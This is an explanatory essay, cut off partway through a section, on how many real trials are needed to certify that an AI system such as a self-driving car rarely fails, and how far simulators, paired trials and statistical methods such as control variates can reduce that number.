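# Can simulation replace real trials in certifying that an AI system rarely fails?

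## How many real trials a reliability claim needs

Reliability testing means running a system many times, counting the failures, and inferring from the count how often the system will fail in use. Engineers test reactor protection systems and aircraft controls this way, and developers of self-driving cars, robots and chatbots have adopted the method. It works well for frequent failures, because an afternoon of testing is enough to expose a system that fails once in ten uses. But if a system must fail no more than once in a million uses, it has to run millions of times before the results are much evidence that it meets that standard. If the system is a car, each run costs money and can injure someone.

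Simulators offer a way round this. A simulator is any model that stands in for the real world, or for the system's users, during a test, and it can produce billions of runs at a small fraction of the price. Developers and regulators then have to decide how many real runs the simulated ones can replace. They can start by calculating how many real runs a claim would need without a simulator, which takes only fairly simple statistics.

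### Terms

A *real trial* is one use of the actual system under real operating conditions, with someone recording the outcome. One use could be a mile driven by a car, a demand on a reactor's shutdown system, or a conversation with a chatbot. The *failure probability*, p, is the chance that a real trial ends in the failure of interest.

That chance depends on the situations the system meets. The probability distribution of those situations is called the *operational profile*, and the same product can have different failure probabilities under different profiles. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) notes that a computer operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers then had no technique for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

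From here on, to *certify* a system means to support a stated upper limit on p, its true failure probability, at a stated confidence, normally 95%. A test has 95% confidence if a system with p at or above the limit would pass it no more than one time in twenty. Concluding that a system that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough would also require an estimate of p from before the testing, though people often read the confidence level this way.

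### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs n trials, sees no failure, and wants to know what limit on p this supports. If p is the true failure probability, a single trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can rule out a given p, at 95% confidence, once that probability has dropped to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

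For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so n ≈ 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/p is the *real-trial floor*. With fewer real trials, testing alone cannot support the claim, even if every trial succeeds.

Each failure during testing raises the number of trials required. If one failure occurs, the tester has to calculate how likely a system exactly at the limit was to fail at most once. Such a system is expected to fail λ = np times, so the condition becomes e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05, which gives λ = 4.74. For two failures, the condition is e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.05, which gives λ = 6.30.

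| Limit on p | Trials with no failure (3/p) | Trials with one failure (4.7/p) | Trials with two failures (6.3/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

The tester has to choose a column in advance. Someone who plans for zero failures, sees one, and then extends the test to 4.7/p trials has given a bad system two chances to pass, which lowers the confidence to about 92%.

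The confidence level changes the multiplier, but the minimum number of trials is always proportional to 1/p. The minimum is 4.6/p at 99% confidence and 0.7/p at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components.

A developer whose system has a true failure probability exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of getting through 3/p trials without a failure. The failure probability has to be about four times lower than the limit for an even chance of passing, and about 28 times lower for a 90% chance. The minimum of 3/p trials is therefore likely to be enough only if the system is much safer than the limit requires.

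### Rates that testing cannot reach

Modest reliability claims need few enough trials that real testing is practical. Littlewood gives the example of a reactor protection system, which has to act only when a demand arises in the plant. Showing with 99% confidence that it fails on no more than one demand in a thousand takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing no more than one in ten thousand takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of that size on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

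A civil aircraft's flight-control system is usually required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. One unit on a test bench would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Ten thousand units running side by side would take 114 years, and test budgets at the time rarely covered more than ten units.

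Butler and Finelli then looked for ways to shorten the testing. One is to test faster than real time, which helps if the system sits idle between inputs. If it receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. But a flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs every second, so there is no idle time to skip. The tester also has to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than the run itself.

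The other way to avoid running so many trials is to extrapolate from debugging. Each time a program fails, engineers fix the fault, and the failure rate drops. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to these drops and extends it. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour target requires a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued to that level, which is a generous assumption, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

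Littlewood explains that progress slows so badly because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early. Fixing them helps a lot, but many faults remain that each cause failures very rarely. In a database of problem reports from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults make up much of the *tail*, the rare situations and outcomes that include the failures certification must account for, and any one of them is unlikely to appear in a test of practical length.

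Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini expressed the limit differently in 1993. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor had no reason beforehand to favour one failure rate over another. The chance that the system runs for another t hours without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. For that chance to reach 99%, the system must first run for 99,000 hours without failure.

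Very reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood points out that civil aircraft have built up service records that support their makers' reliability claims. The makers could not have shown this reliability by testing before the aircraft carried passengers.

### Miles driven and miles needed

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known calculation for self-driving cars. It applied the same formula to US roads, where human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

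Testing for more common harms takes far fewer miles. The minimum is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Finer questions about deaths require billions of miles. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet really is 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing that it is safer at all takes about 11 billion.

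When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total grows by about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). By late October, the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, said the total was over 300 million, according to *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026) from the Chinese car-news site 新浪汽车.

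So the fleet has passed 275 million miles, but that meets the calculation's requirement for matching the human fatality rate only if the record includes no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. Waymo does not publish a separate fatality rate because, it says, the fleet has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The comparison would be rough anyway, because the human rate of 1.09 is an average over all American roads, including motorways, while Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

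Waymo has driven enough miles to show that its cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a drop of 95%. That means about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Three failures raise the multiplier from 3 to 7.75, and dividing 7.75 by 271.3 million miles gives an upper limit of roughly 0.03 such crashes per million miles. This is far below the human benchmark of 0.21, even allowing for some error in the benchmark. Crashes with any reported injury are much more common, at 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

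The arguments over these numbers are mostly about what Waymo compares itself with. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the gap may reflect automatic emergency braking more than self-driving software. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes. But the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

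Tesla said in early 2026 that its customers had driven more than 8 billion miles using its Full Self-Driving software, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet's Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*. That figure is much larger than the others but isn't comparable to them, because in customers' cars the software is a driver-assistance feature, with a person responsible for stepping in. Those miles test the software and the driver together, so they provide little evidence of how often the software would fail alone.

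### What the count takes for granted

The rule of three rests on three assumptions, and real test programmes strain all of them.

The derivation multiplies 1 − p by itself n times, which is valid only if the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. Consecutive miles are not independent, because they share the same weather, the same road and often the same fault. Different cars can share conditions too, and a thousand that pass the same roadworks on the same morning are closer to one trial than to a thousand. If trials came in blocks of ten that always passed or failed together, three million of them would count as only 300,000, and the upper limit they support for p would rise from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵.

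The system also has to stay the same, and AI developers change theirs constantly. Littlewood argues that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, and that trials run before the repair give no information about that damage. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and restarting the count of clean trials from zero. This advice seems even more apt for neural networks, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the fault that prompted it.

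Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases instead of restarting the count with each one, arguing that splitting them up would weaken the statistics. It notes that safety researchers routinely pool several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect so far, but less useful for deciding whether to approve next month's release. Suppose one release drove the entire fleet for three months, or about 50 million miles, with no serious injuries or deaths. That record alone would support an upper limit of 0.06 serious-injury crashes per million miles, well below the human benchmark. For deaths, the upper limit would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Waymo judges each new release against separate acceptance criteria before launch and uses the mileage afterwards to check that process.

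Finally, the operational profile has to stay the same. The cities in Waymo's data have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow, but El Español reports that the company plans to reach Toronto in 2028. The standard of comparison also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got better.

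### Simulators and the hope placed in them

These difficulties would matter less if trials were easier to run, because a developer could then repeat the whole test after every update and add trials in snow. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and listed simulation among the methods that might supplement road testing.

The oldest kind of simulator uses physical equations to compute how the world behaves. In a test of flight controls, for instance, a program can work out how the aircraft would move and feed the matching sensor readings to the real control computer. In 2000, Littlewood counted aviation and nuclear power among the industries where accurate simulation of operating conditions had long been possible. Physics governs most of what the system meets in both industries, whereas a city street is full of people, whose behaviour is much harder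 to describe with equations.

Log replay avoids the equations by running new software on sensor data recorded during a real drive. The scene is authentic, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that if the new software brakes where the old software did not, the surrounding traffic carries on as recorded. Engineers call this open-loop simulation. In a closed-loop simulator, the other road users react to what the car does, so a driver behind may brake or swerve.

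Researchers can also use recordings to reconstruct events in simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their own software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo offers this as early evidence about fatalities while its real mileage is still too small to measure them directly.

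Newer simulators are themselves trained networks. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes *world models*, which learn how an environment changes over time and can then generate possible futures, including the consequences of actions nobody has taken yet. Their output is one form of *synthetic data*, meaning test inputs or outcomes generated by a program rather than recorded from real operation. For chatbots, the equivalent simulator is a second language model that plays the user, such as a customer demanding a refund.

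Simulation is attractive because it can supply far more trials than real testing. Waymo cites tens of billions of simulated miles, and hopes to find the rarest events in simulation before its cars meet them on the road. If a simulated mile counted for as much as a real one, Waymo would already have exceeded the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock thought would take a hundred cars five centuries. Likewise, a million simulated copies of Butler and Finelli's flight computer would complete its million years of testing in a little over a year. But Kalra and Paddock wrote that even with simulation and the other new methods, it might not be possible to establish the safety of autonomous vehicles before the public starts using them.

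## Why the simulator's own error brings the requirement back

A simulated mile would be worth as much as a real one if the simulator were perfect. Every simulator has errors, though, and a tester who wants to count simulated passes towards a certificate has to know how often the simulator is wrong about failures. Finding that out takes real trials. The argument that it takes at least as many as the developer hoped to save has three premises:

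1. A simulated pass is evidence about the real system only so far as the simulator and reality agree about failures.
2. Agreement in ordinary situations does not establish agreement in the tail.
3. Without further assumptions, testers can learn whether the two agree in the tail only from real tail events.

The real system rarely encounters tail events, so a tester who has to wait for them still needs the minimum number of real trials that certification would require without a simulator.

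A system can pass a test in simulation but fail it in reality (a *missed failure*), or fail in simulation but pass in reality (a *false alarm*). Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) that false alarms lead engineers to look for faults that exist only in the simulator, while missed failures create false confidence.

Both kinds appear in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which reports on a small test vehicle that drove the same obstacle courses in reality and in simulation. The vehicle was tested with two driving systems: a neural network that steered directly from camera images, and a chain of modules that located obstacles with LiDAR, a laser scanner, and then planned a path around them.

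| Course | Driving system | Real failures | Simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Camera network | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy | LiDAR modules | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder | Camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Harder | LiDAR modules | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| New room | Camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| New room | LiDAR modules | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The harder course differed from the easy one mainly in having an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The numbers are small, but a tester who had stopped after the easy course would have seen perfect agreement between simulation and real trials, and no sign that the two would disagree on the harder course.

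### The missed-failure inequality

Suppose a tester draws a situation from the operational profile and runs it once in reality and once in simulation. This is a *paired trial*. Whenever the real system fails, the simulated one either fails too or passes, so:

P(real failure) = P(both fail) + P(real system fails, simulated system passes).

The chance that both fail can't be larger than the chance that the simulated system fails. Therefore:

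real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + probability of a missed failure.

More simulated runs can lower the limit on the simulated failure probability with little extra effort, but not the limit on the probability of a missed failure, which is partly a real-world event. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that repeating simulations reduces sampling uncertainty but leaves modelling errors unchanged. To limit the probability of a missed failure, the tester has to run paired trials. The rule of three applies to these as to any other trials, so after n paired trials with no missed failure, the 95% limit is 3/n.

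Suppose a developer runs 10,000 paired trials and then a billion simulated runs, all without a real or simulated failure. With 95% confidence in each limit, the simulated failure probability is at most 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the probability of a real failure that the simulator misses is at most 3 × 10⁻⁴. The real failure probability is then at most the sum, 3.00003 × 10⁻⁴, or about 3.02 × 10⁻⁴ if the sum as a whole is to have 95% confidence. But the 10,000 real trials in the pairs support a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴ by themselves, so the billion simulated runs did not lower the limit. To certify a limit of 10⁻⁶ this way, the developer would need about three million paired trials without a failure, each of which includes a real trial.

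Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) give a slightly different form of the same inequality in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, where they calculate limits on a robot's failure probability from simulated runs alone. Their basic result assumes that the simulator represents the real dynamics exactly. For imperfect simulators they add a margin, α, so that the real failure probability is at most the simulated one plus α. The user has to supply α, and Vincent and colleagues concede that specifying it may be challenging. If the target is 10⁻⁶, α has to be smaller than that, and no number of simulated runs can show that it is.

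Many other methods have the same structure. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes the typical approach as measuring the discrepancy between simulator and reality and then compensating for it. Some methods use paired trials to reduce the variance of the estimate, which can save real trials if the simulator predicts real outcomes well. But the number of real samples still limits how precisely these methods can measure the discrepancy. For example, *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) takes the largest gap between prediction and observation in N random samples. A new sample then stays within that gap with probability at least 1 − ε, at a confidence of 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. At 95% confidence, ε ≈ 3/N, which is the rule of three again.

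### Two worlds that look the same

A short proof shows that no analysis of the 10,000 paired trials can improve on this inequality unless the tester uses knowledge from outside the trials.

In one possible world, World A, the simulator is perfect and the system never fails. World B is the same, including the simulator, except that the real system fails in a small set of situations where the simulated one passes. These situations, which might involve a low sun at a certain angle behind a certain kind of lorry, have a total probability of ε under the operational profile.

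Simulated runs come out the same in both worlds, so the tester can't learn which world is the actual one even from an unlimited number of them. A second simulator doesn't help if it makes the same error. Real trials also come out the same unless one lands in the set. The probability that n independent real trials all miss it is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nε. If ε is 10⁻⁶ and n is 10,000, the results are identical in the two worlds 99% of the time.

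Any rule that uses these results to certify the system at a limit of 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence may certify it in World B no more than 5% of the time. The results differ between the worlds only 1% of the time, so the rule can certify the flawless system in World A no more than 6% of the time. A tester who ignored the results and certified systems at random 5% of the time would do almost as well. If the rule is to always certify the flawless system, the chance that at least one real trial lands in the set must reach 95%, which takes 3/ε trials, or three million.

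The proof shows only that the trials can't rule out World B, not that World B is likely. Anyone who does rule it out must therefore be relying on something else. That could be a physical law under which no such set of situations can exist, or knowledge of where the set is. For example, a tester who suspects the combination of low sun and lorries can stage it instead of waiting for it to occur.

### The price of checking the simulator directly

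A more direct approach is to collect real failures and see how many of them the simulator reproduces. If it reproduces a share c of them, the simulated failure probability is at least c times the real one, so the real failure probability is at most the simulated one divided by c. If a simulator reproduced 90% of real failures, a developer could run it a billion times, and the real failure probability would be at most about 11% higher than the simulated one.

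Suppose the simulator reproduces only 90% of real failures. The chance that it reproduces k randomly chosen failures in a row is 0.9ᵏ, which first drops below 0.05 at k = 29. So if it reproduces all 29 of 29 real failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it reproduces at least 90% of them in general. If it misses one, the tester needs 46 real failures to reach the same conclusion. This is the formula behind the rule of three, with 0.9 in place of 1 − p. Quality engineers use it to choose sample sizes, as Jose (2023) explains.

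NASA uses the number 29 for a very similar purpose. Inspectors of critical metal parts for crewed spacecraft must show, at 95% confidence, that they detect at least 90% of flaws of a given size. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes one approved way to show this, which takes at least 29 flawed specimens. NASA also requires a separate estimate of false calls, because an inspector who reported a flaw in every part would detect every flaw. Likewise, a simulator in which every run ended in a crash would reproduce every real failure.

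NASA can make its flawed specimens in a workshop. A developer who has to wait for real failures faces a much higher cost:

| Share of real failures reproduced | Real failures needed, all reproduced | Average number of real trials at p = 10⁻⁶ | Real failure probability is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 million | 2 × simulated |
| 80% | 14 | 14 million | 1.25 × simulated |
| 90% | 29 | 29 million | 1.11 × simulated |
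| 95% | 59 | 59 million | 1.05 × simulated |

Validating the simulator at the 90% level takes about 29 million real trials, almost ten times the three million needed to certify the system directly. If 29 failures occur in those 29 million trials, the trials support an upper limit of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate without a simulator.

Validating the simulator might still be worthwhile if one validation could serve many versions of the system. Ten releases, each with its own three million real trials, would need slightly more than the 29 million. But one validation can serve them all only if the evidence of the simulator's accuracy still applies to each new release. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that retraining the driving software, replacing a sensor model or modifying the vehicle can all change which discrepancies matter. They recommend developing methods to work out which claims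 need new paired measurements, and don't conclude that every change voids all earlier evidence. For now, a developer has to judge this case by case.

### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Testers can also compare the overall failure rates in simulation and reality, without matching individual failures. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this comparison as a criterion called *Risk Estimation Fidelity*.

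The tester estimates the failure probability per scenario twice, once from real runs (θ̂ʳ) and once from simulated runs (θ̂ˢ). The simulator meets the criterion if

Pr(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε) > 1 − α.

Here ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate, and 1 − α is the confidence. Zhao and colleagues then split the difference between the estimates into three parts, where θˢ and θʳ are the true failure probabilities in simulation and in reality:

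θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ = (θ̂ˢ − θˢ) + (θˢ − θʳ) + (θʳ − θ̂ʳ).

The outer two parts are sampling errors, which shrink as the tester collects more simulated and real runs. The middle part is the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can reduce.

The worked example counts near misses as failures. A car meets 500 scenarios on the road and has 17 near misses, a rate of 0.034. In 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios it has 45, a rate of 0.0225. To pass, the simulator needs at least a 95% probability that the two rates differ by no more than 0.02. The calculated probability is only 0.83, so the simulator fails. Doubling the simulated runs to 4,000, with 102 near misses, raises the probability to 0.91, which is still too low. The developers then improve the simulator, and 2,000 new runs produce 58 near misses. This brings the probability just above 0.95, and the simulator passes.

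With the simulator approved, the developers run 50,000 scenarios and get a near-miss rate of 0.0283, with a 95% interval from 0.0269 to 0.0298. This interval covers only the simulated rate. The real rate could differ from it by the tolerance of 0.02, so it could be nearly 0.05. The original 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios already support an upper limit of about 0.05 without any simulation. As in the example with a billion clean runs, running more simulations doesn't narrow the possible gap between the simulated and real rates.

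Zhao and colleagues warn that the criterion is unreliable when failures are very rare, because a small real sample will usually contain none. If the 500 road scenarios and the 2,000 simulated ones had all passed, both estimates would be zero, as would their difference and the estimated sampling error, so the simulator would appear to meet any tolerance. A program that always printed "pass" would get the same result. The formulas in the example also rely on a normal approximation, which Zhao and colleagues say breaks down for rare failures. They conclude that failing the criterion is a good sign that the simulator is inaccurate or the sample unrepresentative, but that passing doesn't prove the simulator faithful. Proof would also need evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development.

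Comparing totals can also hide the simulator's errors, even when failures are common. The simulator's bias equals the probability of a false alarm minus the probability of a missed failure. If the simulator misses a failure in 3% of cases and raises a false alarm in another 3%, the bias is zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that two matching estimates may come from very different failures, and suggest improving the criterion by penalizing missed failures more than false alarms.

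### Why realism scores don't settle the matter

Developers often describe a simulator's quality with a single realism score. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, reports 99.7% for its simulator. Waabi's engineers rebuild a real drive in the simulator, let the same software drive both versions, and measure how far apart the two paths are (Urtasun, 2025, *Simulator realism*). The score is 100 × (1 − the average relative distance).

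This method is better than comparing overall statistics because, as Urtasun explains, a simulator might show the right number of hard braking events for the wrong reasons. The simulated truck might brake for pedestrians who aren't there, while the real one brakes for scraps of tyre on a motorway. Pairing the drives exposes the difference. But the score is an average over drives, so rare errors barely change it, even when they are large. If a completely wrong path counts as a relative distance of 1, a simulator that was perfect in 997 drives out of 1,000 and completely wrong in the other three would also score 99.7%. For a system that fails once in a million uses, missing every failure would lower the score by 0.0001 percentage points. Waabi's example drives are lane changes, merges and an exit ramp, all of which went well.

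Scores for simulated traffic can have a similar problem. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge ranks models of how other road users behave. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), its realism score combines measures of speed and acceleration, distance to other objects, collisions and position on the road. Collisions and road departures count double. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) argues that they deserve the extra weight because human drivers almost never do these things, which makes them clear signs of unrealistic driving. That is sensible for modelling ordinary traffic, but a model in which nobody ever crashed would lose very little on such a score, and a certifier needs to know how the car copes when somebody crashes.

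A simulator can also look convincing and still produce the wrong behaviour. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines several kinds of fidelity for a synthetic image. The kind that is strictest about appearance requires the image's pixels to be close to those of a real image of the same scene. But a neural network can respond differently to two images that look identical to a person, so close pixels guarantee the same output only if that network tolerates the remaining difference. *Safety-aware fidelity* ignores appearance and depends on whether the network makes the same dangerous mistakes on both images. Blurring a pedestrian matters if the pedestrian is directly ahead of the car, but not if the car is slow and 200 metres away. When Cheng and colleagues tuned an image generator against real street photographs, the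 settings that best reproduced dangerous mistakes were not necessarily the best for other kinds of fidelity.

Some developers have started to measure separately how well simulators reproduce failures. For the driving world model in *X-World 1.6* (2026), reviewers compare each simulation with the original case and judge how well it reproduces the failure. They record visual changes separately, so that better-looking images don't count as better reproduction. Measuring failure reproduction is still uncommon in research. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found that 107 compared sensor data or perception, while only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. They call for new benchmarks of paired runs that show the full table of passes and failures in simulation and reality, with separate results for cases close to the pass mark.

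### Simulators that are harsher than reality

One objection to the first premise is that a simulator doesn't need to agree with reality as long as its errors are all on the safe side. An engineer could give the simulated car weaker brakes and worse sensors than the real one. If the simulated car fails whenever the real car would, the real failure probability is at most the simulated one, however many false alarms there are.

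This is correct, and the premise is stronger than it needs to be, because certification requires only that missed failures be rare enough. But the developer still has to show that the simulator is harsher than reality in the tail, and harshness in one place is poor evidence of harshness in another. In the small-vehicle experiments, the camera network failed all five simulated runs on the harder course and passed all five real ones, but in the new room it passed all three simulated runs and failed all three real ones.

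Simulation can also make a system safer without certifying it. Engineers can repair a fault they find in simulation and confirm is real, even if the simulator is wrong about other things. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers took two tests that a car had failed in simulation and ran them eight times on a track. Five of the runs were unsafe, including one collision. This is a very efficient way to find problems, but it doesn't show how many the simulator missed.

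### Known physics

The best reply to the second premise is that the same laws often govern ordinary and rare situations. A car's stopping distance depends on its speed, its tyres and the friction of the road, in routine driving and just before a crash alike. If engineers have confirmed the equations and measured the friction, they can trust the simulator's predictions for emergency stops they have never tried. Aviation regulators accept flight models on similar grounds. Physics rules out any World B that would require the car to break the laws of motion.

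The small-vehicle experiments support this reply. The researchers repeated the harder course with the LiDAR modules, but bypassed perception by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real vehicle, which had failed four of eight runs, now passed all eight, as the simulated one did. The distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The simulator had modelled the vehicle's movement well, but it had missed failures because its simulated sensing was too clean.

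Mathematicians can make the reply precise by assuming that the gap between a model and the real system changes smoothly. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) measure the gap at sample states chosen so that every other state is close to one of them. If the gap can't grow faster than a known rate, its size at the samples limits its size at the states nobody has tested. This gets round the 3/n limit by adding knowledge that the trials didn't provide, namely a maximum rate of change for the gap and a limit on how much the outcome varies at random.

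Such guarantees can fail when their assumptions are false. An earlier method assumed that the system had no randomness. When Sangeerth and colleagues ran a controller based on it 1,000 times on a simulated wheeled robot with realistic noise, 44 runs ended in collisions. Their tests of an improved method don't show that it works on a physical system, because the "real" system in those tests is itself a detailed simulator. Smoothness is also a much safer assumption for wheels and brakes than for a neural network, which can change its answer completely after a tiny change in the image.

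Known physics therefore refutes the second premise for the parts of a system that well-tested equations describe, within the range where engineers have tested them, but not for perception or the behaviour of other people. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that even when each component matches reality, the complete system may not, because timing, feedback and errors that occur together affect how the components interact.

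### Failures borrowed from elsewhere

The 29-failure calculation assumes that the developer waits for the finished system to fail. A developer can dispute the third premise by arguing that many real failures already exist. There are detailed records of human drivers' crashes, earlier versions of the software failed more often than the current one, and engineers can stage dangerous situations on test tracks. A prototype that fails once in a thousand uses produces 29 failures in about 29,000 trials, while a system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ would need about 29 million.

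Reconstructing a human crash can show that a simulator handles the road and the vehicles' movements correctly, but not that it reproduces the driving software's mistakes, because the software wasn't driving. When Waymo tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes, it had no real run of the software in the same crashes to compare the results with.

Failures of an earlier version are more useful, since the developer can run the old software in the simulator and see whether it fails again. But engineers have usually repaired those faults, so the failures that remain in the current version are ones that earlier testing didn't find, and the simulator may be worse at reproducing them. Developers may also have used the old failures to improve the simulator, in which case reproducing them is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues advise keeping the data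 for evaluating a simulator separate from the data used to train or calibrate it.

Staged tests use the current system, but only in situations that somebody thought of. They can be very informative about those situations. In the 2020 track tests, one scenario looked safe in simulation, with a minimum distance of 5.85 metres, but the first real run was a near miss at 1.94 metres.

The value of borrowed failures as evidence depends on how closely they resemble the current system's own. Suppose the simulator reproduces at least 90% of the borrowed failures, and a share w of the current system's failures have the same causes and are just as easy to reproduce. Then the simulator reproduces at least 0.9w of the current system's failures. If w is one half, that is 45%, and the real failure probability is at most about 2.2 times the simulated one. Most developers would gladly accept a factor of two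 for a thousandfold reduction in trials. So the third premise is too strong if it means that only the finished system's own failures can be evidence about the tail. But the reduction depends on w, which the developer can't measure directly without real failures of the current system.

NASA faces a milder version of this problem when it lets inspectors practise on artificial flaws. Koshti and colleagues describe a *transfer function* that relates the signal from a machined notch to the signal from a natural crack of the same size. Inspectors know what kind of flaw they are looking for, so they can compare the two in a laboratory. A developer whose driving network has not yet failed does not know what its next failure will look like, and has to justify a value of w some other way.

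## What paired real and simulated trials can save

A developer who can't justify an assumption about the simulator's errors can still use the simulator if real trials correct for those errors. Statisticians have developed three ways to do this: control variates, prediction-powered inference and betting. With all three, a good simulator reduces the number of real trials needed, and a bad one wastes effort but doesn't make the conclusion unsound. The savings can be large for everyday measurements, such as the distance a car keeps from other traffic, but they almost disappear for failures that happen once in a million uses.

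### Control variates

Suppose a developer measures how close a car comes to other vehicles in n real situations. The average is an unbiased estimate of what the car does in general, but it depends partly on luck, because the n situations may be easier than usual. A simulator can show how lucky the sample was. The developer runs the same n situations in simulation, along with k extra situations drawn from the same operational profile. If the simulated car keeps further from other vehicles in the n situations than in the extra ones, the n situations were probably easy, and the developer lowers the real average to compensate:

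estimate = real average − β × (simulated average in the n situations − simulated average in the k extra situations).

The simulated measurement is the *control variate*, and β sets how strongly it adjusts the real average.

If the simulator overstates every distance by two metres, both simulated averages rise by two metres and the difference between them stays the same. Errors that vary from one situation to another also cancel on average. Both sets of situations come from the same profile, so the two simulated averages have the same expected value and the adjustment averages out to zero, however inaccurate the simulator is.

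The size of the saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between real and simulated results in the same situation. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)),

where σ² is the variance of the real results. Without a simulator it would be σ²/n. If ρ is zero, the best β is also zero and the developer is left with the ordinary average.

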